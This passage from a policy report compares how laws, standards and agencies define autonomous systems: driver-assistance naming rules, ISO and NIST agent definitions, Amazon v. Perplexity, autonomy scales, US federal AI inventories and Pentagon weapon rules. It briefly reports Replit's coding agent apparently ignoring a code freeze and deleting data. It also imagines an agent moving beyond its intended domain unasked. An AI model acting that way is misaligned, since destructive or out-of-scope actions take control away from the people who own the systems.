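The order also does not cover near misses or crashes that an alert driver prevented. California's takeover reports would include some of these for a test vehicle, but not for a customer's Tesla. Crash reporting also depends on somebody noticing an event, so it suits cars better than hiring software.

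### Limits on what makers may call a feature

California also regulates what companies call these features. Under SB 1398, a 2022 law, dealers and manufacturers must give buyers a notice that explains what a driver-assistance feature does and what its limits are. The law also makes it a deceptive practice to name or describe such a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. Companies therefore gain less from telling regulators that a feature is driver assistance while marketing it to customers as self-driving.

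However, enforcement of naming rules is slow. The DMV's decision against Tesla came more than three years after its first accusation and nine years after the name "Full Self-Driving" appeared. The 2022 law is also written for companies that sell cars, so it is doubtful that it covers the name of a taxi service. Waymo's proposal would close that gap.

Even a good name for the feature can't ensure that drivers pay attention. The committee cites research on drivers who text or sleep while the system steers, and who hang weights on the wheel to fool its sensors. In 2024, California banned devices that defeat driver monitoring. But drivers still see less reason to keep watching as the car drives more reliably.

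SB 1315, a 2026 bill, was mainly about a driver's right to switch automation off. It was written by Christopher Cabaldon, the senator behind the failed definition of agentic AI. An early version also put Level 2 cars in a category named "advanced autonomous driving system". The committee objected that this would in effect call virtually every new car autonomous, a confusion that the 2022 law was meant to prevent.

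Cabaldon's bill then adopted the term "advanced driver assistance system" for Level 2 only. It would also have required the DMV to consider adding questions to the driving test on the difference between Level 2 and higher levels. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 13 August, but it was moved to the inactive file on 30 August at an Assembly member's request, and the session ended without a final vote. The 2022 law on names remains in force.

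### Britain's self-driving test

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle may count as self-driving. A vehicle qualifies if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally, at least in specified places or circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The safety principles guiding the decision must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

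Authorisation also makes a named company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the feature is on. Texas relies on the applicant's statement at the authorisation stage, whereas the British government can ask for evidence and refuse authorisation.

The Act also lets ministers reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to market any other vehicle to drivers. A second offence covers other marketing that is likely to confuse drivers about whether a car needs watching, so a firm can't avoid liability by inventing a new term. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve and expected the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how firms respond to it.

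A carmaker could respond by never applying for self-driving status. The test for that status begins with what the maker designed the car to do, and the government examines only companies that seek it. A company could sell a car that hardly ever makes a mistake, describe it without exaggeration as driver assistance, and tell the owner to watch the road. The company would break neither rule on marketing, and if the owner stopped paying attention after a year of uneventful trips, she would still legally be the driver.

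## Technical standards: what ISO and NIST mean by an autonomous agent

California could put the SAE levels of driving automation into its vehicle code because car engineers had already agreed on them. Software engineers have no similar agreement about AI agents. ISO/IEC 22989, the main international vocabulary for AI, reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or field of use, which excludes almost every agent on sale. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same word for agents that shop or write code unattended. A firm can therefore truthfully call a product autonomous in its advertising and deny that it is autonomous in a contract.

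### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Technical standards are voluntary when published. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) cannot fine anyone for ignoring theirs. Their standards start to bind firms when a customer, regulator or legislature relies on them.

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to put it in a contract. If the supermarket chain's contract requires the vendor of its hiring assistant to follow a security standard and the vendor doesn't, the chain can sue for breach, even though no statute mentions the standard. Large buyers and financial supervisors can also press vendors to follow a standard without a lawsuit. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' expectations, especially in finance.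 A vendor that ignores them may fail a bank's supplier checks even if it breaks no law.

The EU has a more formal method, the *harmonised standard*. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn a law's general requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission has published a reference to the finished standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

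The Commission requested standards for the AI Act on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality, bias and several other subjects. Most are late, so CEN and CENELEC decided to let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication if they pass the vote at the consultation stage, according to Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 drafts.

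Like the Act, the drafts have no separate category for agents, but two of them are relevant to agents. The draft on risk management requires a provider to consider the system's level of autonomy when identifying risks. The draft on cybersecurity raises the question of where to enforce limits on what an agent may do. A developer can write "never delete customer data" into the model's instructions, or give the agent a database account without permission to delete. The model may fail to follow the instruction, as Replit's coding agent apparently did with Jason Lemkin's code freeze, but it can't delete data through an account that lacks the permission.

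Nannini and colleagues also cite a more pessimistic report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Outsiders could hardly check this conclusion in early 2026, because most of the draft standards were still confidential.

### Agents and autonomy in ISO's vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the document numbered 22989, places no duties on anyone. But other standards and contracts can borrow its terms, and Europe's standards bodies adopted it in 2023. Four of its definitions matter here:

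- An *AI agent* is an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve its goals.
- An *automated* system works without human intervention under specified conditions.
- An *autonomous* system can change its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight".
- A *heteronomous* system operates under the constraint of such intervention, control or oversight.

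Read literally, this wording defines an agent so broadly that it covers a thermostat. ISO also counts "cognitive" actions, such as producing a prediction, so a hiring assistant that only scores applicants takes actions, just as one that sends the rejections does. Almost no system meets ISO's definition of autonomy, however, so most AI products are probably agents in ISO's terms but not autonomous agents.

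Clause 5.13 of the standard ranks systems by their degree of automation and puts autonomy above the highest degree. The hiring assistant could be at almost any level, depending on how the supermarket sets it up:

| Level | What the system does | Hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing without a person's full control | Shows the applications the manager opens |
| 1, assistance | Assists a person | Summarises applications |
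| 2, partial automation | Performs some functions while a person stays in control | Scores applicants; the manager approves each decision |
| 3, conditional automation | Performs a specific task while a person stands ready to take over | Sends rejections at midnight unless the manager cancels them |
| 4, high automation | Performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | Rejects applicants and books interviews; the manager chooses among the rest |
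| 5, full automation | Performs its entire mission without outside intervention | Fills all ten jobs |
| 6, autonomy | Can change its goals or domain of use without outside control | Gives up recruiting and starts setting wages |

A vendor has some influence over the level through how it describes the mission. If the mission is to fill ten jobs, the self-acting assistant does only part of it and reaches level 4, but if the mission is only to arrange interviews, the same assistant does all of it and reaches level 5.

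### A truthful denial

The EU AI Act refers to systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", while ISO refers to "varying levels of automation". ISO uses autonomy to mean a separate step beyond full automation, whereas in the Act it is a range that begins just above manual operation.

Suppose the supermarket chain asks its suppliers whether their products contain autonomous AI. The vendor of the self-acting assistant can answer no and cite ISO/IEC 22989, because people set the assistant's goal of filling ten jobs and the assistant can't change it. That answer would be true even if the assistant rejected 270 applicants overnight and nobody read any of the applications.

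The answer would not change the assistant's class under the AI Act or its treatment under data protection law, because those laws have their own tests. It could matter where a contract, insurance form or company policy uses "autonomous" without defining it. The chain's purchasing staff would probably take "not autonomous" to mean that a person checks the decisions.

ISO had a good reason to distinguish an agent that works unsupervised towards its owner's goal from one that replaces that goal. The two create different problems, and engineers need a word for each. But ISO uses "autonomous" for the second, rarer kind, while most people use it for the first. A buyer would learn more by asking which actions a product takes without approval than by asking whether it is autonomous.

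Specialists also disagree about how to read the definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites it as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. Nannini and colleagues think it describes a theoretical capability that belongs to "the domain of science fiction". On the first reading, the supermarket might make its assistant autonomous by removing the manager, but on the second, no setting available to the supermarket could make it autonomous.

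The remark about science fiction applies better to changing goals than to changing domains of use. If a manager told an office agent to "solve the staff shortage at weekends", it might first rearrange the rota and then start screening job applicants, because that looked like the next useful step. If its maker intended it only for scheduling, it would have moved into a new domain without anyone telling it to. A lawyer could argue that it meets the ISO definition. The vendor would reply that the manager could have stopped it at any time, so it was never free of outside control.

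ISO defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so a system that set its own objectives might be too autonomous to count as an AI system.

ISO's current revision, a draft amendment on generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds terms such as "foundation model", "prompt" and "token" but does not change the entries for agents and autonomy or the table of automation. National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), gives 17 March 2027 as its publication date. The committee could still change the definitions through a second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025), which it registered as a project on 26 October 2025 without stating a subject.

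### NIST's initiative on agents

NIST uses "autonomous" in its everyday sense. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions" and able to work autonomously for hours, debug code, manage emails and buy goods, but it does not define the term. An agent could do all of these things and remain heteronomous in ISO's terms.

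According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to help industry fill them. It will also support open protocols, the shared technical rules that let one firm's agent work with another firm's service. Its work will also include research into the security and identity of agents. NIST wants the US to lead in international standards bodies, so its looser use of "autonomous" may eventually compete with ISO's in ISO's own committees.

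The initiative began mostly with consultation. CAISI asked for comments by 9 March on agent security, including new kinds of attack, human supervision, logging of agents' actions and incident response. It also planned meetings from April on the obstacles to using AI in finance, health care and education. NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead", but it does not appear to have published a finished standard from the initiative or a settled definition of an agent.

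NIST's work on identity can go ahead without a definition of an agent. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and took comments until 2 April. Pillsbury explains that the project would explore how to authenticate software and agents (verify which program is making a request) and how to set and enforce their permissions. It may lead to a demonstration that applies existing identity standards to agents. Since the project also covers ordinary software, a vendor gains nothing by arguing that its product is not an agent.

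An agent's identity also affects the evidence about human involvement. If the hiring assistant logs in with the manager's password, the chain's records attribute 270 rejections to her. If the assistant has its own account, the records show which rejections it sent and which ones she approved or reversed. An investigator would need the second kind of record to decide, under Californian or EU rules, whether a person made the decisions. Even those records can't show whether she thought about an application before approving or reversing a rejection.

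### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, shows what can happen when an agent looks like its user. Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional AI "Assistant" that can shop on Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how this works. Comet runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's page. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the customer's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

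Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself in the *user-agent string*, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon alleged that it could not tell the Assistant's activity from a human customer's.

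In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. The district judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the question was close but sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for the duration of the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if the customers had let the Assistant into their accounts.

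The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, with help from the Assistant. The Assistant itself could not have accessed them in the legal sense, because the CFAA concerns access by a person, not by a tool, "however advanced it is". The court was also reluctant to interpret broadly a law that carries criminal penalties. If Perplexity had gained unauthorised access, its customers might have faced prosecution for helping it.

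On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws, on the facts of this product. It expressly declined to create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open other claims, such as tort claims (for civil wrongs). So the decision does not establish that an agent may pass itself off as its user's ordinary browser. Amazon might also argue that concealing an agent breaches its terms of service.

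The ruling still gives firms a reason to design agents so that the firms' own computers don't connect directly to the websites the agents use, as Wilson Sonsini advises. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre and logged in to Amazon from there, its servers would be communicating with Amazon's, and the court's main reason for ruling in Perplexity's favour would be gone. The customer could still give the same instruction and receive the same toaster, and the browser's location has no bearing on how closely the customer supervises the purchase.

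A reliable way to identify agents would let Amazon apply its rules and help settle whether a customer or her software had ordered something by mistake. But Perplexity had reason to refuse to label its Assistant, since Amazon wanted to use the label to block it. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the appeals court that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On its own, a duty to identify agents would mainly help large websites exclude competitors' agents. It would be fairer if it came with a right of access, such as the one the draft federal AI AGENT Act would give consumers' authorised shopping agents.

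### One coding agent on several scales

Researchers and governments have also tried to grade agents instead of sorting them into two groups. We can compare the results using a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a company's website. It reads a bug report, plans the fix, edits a copy of the code and runs tests for two hours without help. A programmer must approve the new version before the agent publishes it. This agent is at level 4 in ISO's table because it does part of its mission without intervention.

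The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues, grades agents by the user's role:

1. As an *operator*, the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a *collaborator*, she shares the planning and the work with it.
3. As a *consultant*, she gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, she decides only on risky steps or ones specified in advance.
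5. As an *observer*, she can watch the agent and stop it.

The programmer is an approver, so the coding agent is at level 4. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability. A developer could make even a very capable agent wait for the user at every step.

Morris and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on levels of artificial general intelligence, link autonomy and capability more closely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they grade autonomy by the AI's role and suggest that higher levels become possible as capabilities improve. Their five roles are tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The coding agent is probably an "expert", since it leads the work and takes feedback, but not yet an "agent", a term they reserve for full autonomy. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user's role instead of the AI's, so a vendor that advertised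 "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either of two different products.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE driving levels to measure autonomy, with level 5 for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The coding agent falls below level 5 because of its approval step. They also rate agents on three other dimensions, which are efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle. The four ratings form a profile and aren't averaged, so low autonomy doesn't hide high efficacy.

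Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The voluntary framework separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the tools and systems it can use and what it may do with them. It advises firms to limit both before they deploy an agent, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The coding agent has moderate autonomy, and its action-space is fairly wide because it can change a live website.

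*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* borrows a capability scale that runs from deterministic systems, through adaptable and cooperative ones, to systems that modify or copy themselves. The coding agent has no clear place on this scale because language models are usually unpredictable and hard to interpret, while every level for unpredictable systems also requires them to be transparent.

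The other scales give the coding agent roughly similar grades, but each scale's grade would change differently if the company removed the approval step, or kept it and gave the agent the password to the live customer database.

| Scale | Coding agent at first | Without the approval step | With the database password |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level 4, not autonomous | Level 5, still not autonomous | No change |
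| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer | No change |
| Morris and colleagues | Probably level 4, expert | Level 5, agent | No change |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy below level 5 | More autonomy | More efficacy |
| Singapore | Moderate autonomy, fairly wide action-space | More autonomy | Wider action-space |

The password may well be the more dangerous change. With it, the agent could delete every customer's records during its two hours of unsupervised testing, before the programmer sees anything to approve. Yet the agent's grade would stay the same on three of the five scales. A rule that tied safeguards to any of those three would miss the kind of access that made the Replit accident possible.

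Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile and Singapore's framework handle this case better, though they are more complex. A legislator can write "level 4 and above" into a statute, but would find it much harder to draft a threshold for a profile with four dimensions. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position in the EU depends on the field in which it works, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and that its internal design matters little. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the coding agent, that list would include the database password even if the agent's autonomy grade never changed.

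None of the scales accounts for careless approval. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which the developer *designs* an agent to act without user involvement. As with the SAE levels, the grade depends on what the developer intended, so a programmer who approves every version within a second still counts as an approver.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a particular environment. An independent assessor could at least test whether the agent waits for approval when its developer claims it does. But the certificate would be valid only for the tools and environment the assessor had examined, and the company could give the agent further access, such as a database password, the next day.

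## Government purchasing, AI inventories and autonomous weapons

A government that buys AI needs a rule for deciding which systems require extra care. The office that applies the rule is often the one that wants to use the software. If it decides that a system requires extra care, its own staff have to test the system, write an assessment and hear appeals. Officials therefore share some of vendors' reasons for deciding that a system doesn't require it.

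### A principal basis for a decision

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for US federal agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, usually called M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president. M-25-21 sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect may be on a person's rights, health or safety, or on access to a job, a loan or a public service.

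Under M-25-21, whether AI is high-impact depends on how much its output matters to the decision, so software that only prints a number can qualify. This is true "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't remove a system from the category simply by requiring someone to click to approve its output. A careful reviewer can still affect the classification indirectly, because the output may stop being a principal basis for the decision if she relies mainly on other evidence.

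Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment and have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these safeguards, and must stop using any high-impact AI that lacks them.

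Suppose a federal agency buys the supermarket's hiring assistant to fill ten clerical jobs. The assistant is plainly high-impact if it acts on its own, or if it scores applicants and a manager approves each score in two seconds. If she reads every application, the agency could argue that the score is only one input among several. That argument is weaker under M-25-21 than it would be in New York City. M-25-21 refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, while a score escapes the city's hiring law if it weighs slightly less than the other criteria.

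M-25-21 also classifies uses instead of products. If an agency bought a general office agent to draft emails and later used it to rank applicants, the ranking would need its own classification, regardless of which uses the vendor's brochure excluded. This avoids much of the trouble that general-purpose agents cause under the EU's AI Act, provided the agency notices the new use.

A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires agencies to make an initial determination, when buying AI, of whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. For a general agent, that determination can only be a guess about how staff will use it.

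### Who can take a use off the list

M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. "An appropriate agency official" can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact. The official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing but does not need the officer's approval. The chief AI officer can reopen the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision with its justification.

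The memorandum does not specify who is "appropriate". For the related task of accepting an AI system's risks, Vought encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the results of the programme that uses it. Those officials understand the work best, but they may also depend on the software to meet their targets. Chief AI officers have mixed duties too, because they must promote AI as well as manage its risks. MeriTalk quotes a fact sheet that calls them "change agents and AI advocates". The independent review happens only after an agency has classified a use as high-impact, so the reviewer plays no part in that decision.

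The list also has a drafting problem. It covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 categories. An official who thinks a hiring score is not a principal basis could argue that the presumption never applied and there is nothing to document. The better reading is that any use in a listed category needs a written explanation, because the procedure would otherwise cover almost no cases.

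Agencies have two other ways to avoid the safeguards. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the officer certifies them, but the memorandum does not specify how many users a pilot can have or how long it can last.

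### What the federal inventory shows

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's consolidated file for 2025, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classified 445 of them as high-impact and another 110 as "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". They thus decided that about one in five of these 555 uses was not high-impact. Some of those decisions may be right, since a category presumed high-impact can include minor uses, but the count alone is not enough to tell those from evasion.

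Agencies also differ greatly in the share of AI uses they classify as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classified two of its 447. Health and Human Services does a lot of research and administration, which explains part of the difference but perhaps not all of it. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that agencies' compliance plans also varied widely in their approach to high-impact uses.

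Veterans Affairs also provides evidence that agencies do not always choose the lower-risk category for their AI uses. It classifies "Summarization of Clinical Data" and a voice bot for call centres as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). Vendors usually present summary tools as mere assistance, and Colorado's law on automated decisions excludes many of them. But a doctor who reads only the summary may miss an allergy that it left out.

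The inventory contains much less about safeguards. For 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics found no answer on testing before deployment. Agencies had completed the testing for 45 and were working on it for 82. They reported an established appeal process for 16 uses, one in progress for 78 and no applicable process for 34, and gave no answer for the other 317. Some agencies that left blanks may have started work on the safeguards but not finished, because the inventory is for 2025 and the deadline was in April 2026. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed their assessments and described the work as in progress.

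The classification also affects what the public can see. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify many uses of ordinary commercial software together, but must report each high-impact use individually. If staff screened applicants with a standard office assistant and the agency classified this as not high-impact, the use might never appear as a separate entry, leaving researchers no entry to check for misclassification.

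GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI, so not all the errors came from agencies hiding systems.

### Agents in federal contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use for purchases. In March 2026 it circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which covers all AI systems and does not define agents or put them in a separate class. The word "agentic" appears once, in a paragraph on human oversight. If a system uses "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes", it must summarise the steps between input and output and make the summary available to the government.

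That wording gives a vendor little reason to argue that its product isn't an agent, since most current language models reason or retrieve documents anyway. A summary helps an official reconstruct what happened, but it does not make the system wait for approval before it acts. One criticism at a public session in July was that summaries "may give a false sense of security", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Full records of the reasoning would give investigators more evidence, but still only after a mistaken payment.

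Sellers had objected to the March draft's wide scope. In its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, cited California's narrowing of its rules on automated decisions as a model for the federal clause.

GSA did narrow the clause, but on a different basis. In June it published a revised draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the new version applies only when a large language model processes government data. It exempts models embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and models that are "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase.

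Neither exception depends on what the model can do by itself. If an agency bought an accounting package whose built-in agent pays invoices, a contracting officer could treat the agent as incidental to the accounting and leave out the clause. The officer would have to include the clause if the agency separately bought a chatbot that answers questions about travel expenses. This difference makes some sense because the clause mainly protects government data, but it would be a mistake to rely on the clause to control agents.

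The trade groups expect disputes over both exceptions. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller software firms, warns that ChatGPT might count as a common commercial product while a specialist medical or financial model would not. The draft also doesn't settle whether the clause would start to apply if a firm added a language model to software that an agency already uses. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), asks GSA to exempt AI features in any commercial product, including features that reach a model through an outside connection. That change would exempt many of the agents now built into office software.

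The June draft mentions agents' behaviour in definitions that deal with ownership. It lists "agent actions" among the ways a contractor's own material can enter a result, and it defines "data outputs" to include any "action produced by the LLM". The government would own all data outputs, so it would apparently own these actions too. In July GSA officials said the text was not final.

### California's empty inventory

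California requires its Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses, develops, buys or proposes to buy. The department has had to report to the legislature every year since January 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's test is broader than the federal one because a system only has to "assist" with a significant decision.

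In 2025 CalMatters reported that the first inventory contained no systems, because state bodies had told the department they had none. The news site pointed to two systems that seemed to belong in it. California's prisons use software called COMPAS to score how likely prisoners are to reoffend. During the pandemic, the state's employment department used automated fraud scores to delay unemployment claims, many of which proved genuine.

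The department explained that it depended on other agencies to report accurately. It might know that an agency had bought a product but not whether or how staff used it.

An empty list is hard to reconcile with the word "assist". The prison service might argue that a COMPAS score only helps staff choose a rehabilitation programme, which has no legal or similarly significant effect. The employment department could say that it no longer used its scores in the same way. Either argument might succeed, but nobody can examine the reasons when the inventory has no entries. The federal rules, despite their narrower test, produced 445 high-impact entries and a separate count of 110 uses that agencies had considered and rejected. Listing presumed categories and requiring a written reason for each exception may therefore matter more than broad wording.

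### New York City's self-reported tools

The New York State Comptroller first examined New York City agencies' use of AI in an audit published in 2023. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up, which found that by April 2026 the city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess risks. But the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and relied on agencies to report the ones they used. Some risk assessments took place only on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

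The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have reported more honestly, used more software, or done both. Without an independent count, the city can't tell how many tools the report omits.

The city was due to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for complaints. City Hall later told City & State that the budget included six posts for the office, but had announced nothing more about its work.

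Six people could not inspect every tool, but they could compare each agency's list with its contracts and payments, then ask about any software missing from the list. California could do the same. This method would probably find a product like COMPAS, because agencies have to buy it. It would work less well for a free chatbot, or for an AI feature added in an update to software the agency already has.

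### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, after someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous* weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on the technology's sophistication.

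The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version that referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human". The change makes little difference because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

The classification determines who must approve the weapon. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Before the military puts such a weapon into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it. Among other things, the officials check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions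 if it can't complete an attack as intended, and that tests are realistic.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, but they still need testing, trained operators, understandable controls and a legal review. A developer therefore gains less from having a weapon classed as semi-autonomous than a business gains from falling outside California's rules on automated decisions.

### A missile that finds its target after launch

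Suppose an operator sees a column of enemy tanks on a surveillance image and fires a missile at it from 40 kilometres away. The missile flies to the area, switches on its seeker, finds a tank and steers into it. Nobody approves that particular tank, but the missile is still semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because the operator selected the column, which counts as a "specific target group".

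This holds only if the operator follows procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the selected tanks. If the flight takes four minutes and the tanks drive at 30 kilometres an hour, they can move two kilometres before the missile arrives. The operator has to consider where the tanks might go, what else is nearby and when the seeker should switch on.

If the operator sent the same missile to look for any tank of a certain model, the missile would be selecting the target itself. The directive explicitly states that a type of tank does not count as a "specific target group". The same weapon can therefore be classed as autonomous or not, depending on how the military intends to use it.

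Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to ten kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that whole area for tanks, the operator's original choice has little effect on what they hit. The directive doesn't specify when a scattered group stops being the group the operator selected.

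### A drone that waits for a click

Suppose a drone patrols an area, recognises vehicles, ranks them by importance and shows them to an operator. It attacks only the ones she clicks. The drone is semi-autonomous, because the directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to find and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator, as long as the operator controls which ones they attack.

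The drone carries out most of the steps leading to her decision, much as the hiring assistant does in its scoring set-up. The definition sets no minimum time for her to look at the image. If she approved 30 targets in one minute, she would still formally have selected them. The general duty to allow appropriate human judgment could make such a process unacceptable, but it wouldn't necessarily move the drone into the class that needs senior review.

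A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, such as a drone, needs the senior review even if its operators normally approve its actions with a click. SB 1106, California's failed bill on agentic AI, did not clearly settle the equivalent question.

The Pentagon's rule still depends on intention. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets on its own, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has chosen. A drone that could act on its own, but whose maker and users intend it always to wait for an operator's choice, fits both definitions. The rule seems to resolve this conflict in favour of intention, because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously.

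Anduril's Altius drones may be such a case. According to Just Security, they can carry out a whole mission themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. If the military later removed that step, under the directive the drone would count as a modified weapon and need its own review, unless an exemption applied. That change in permission would be reviewed only if somebody reported it.

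| Weapon and use | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a chosen tank column | Operator selects the group | Semi-autonomous | No |
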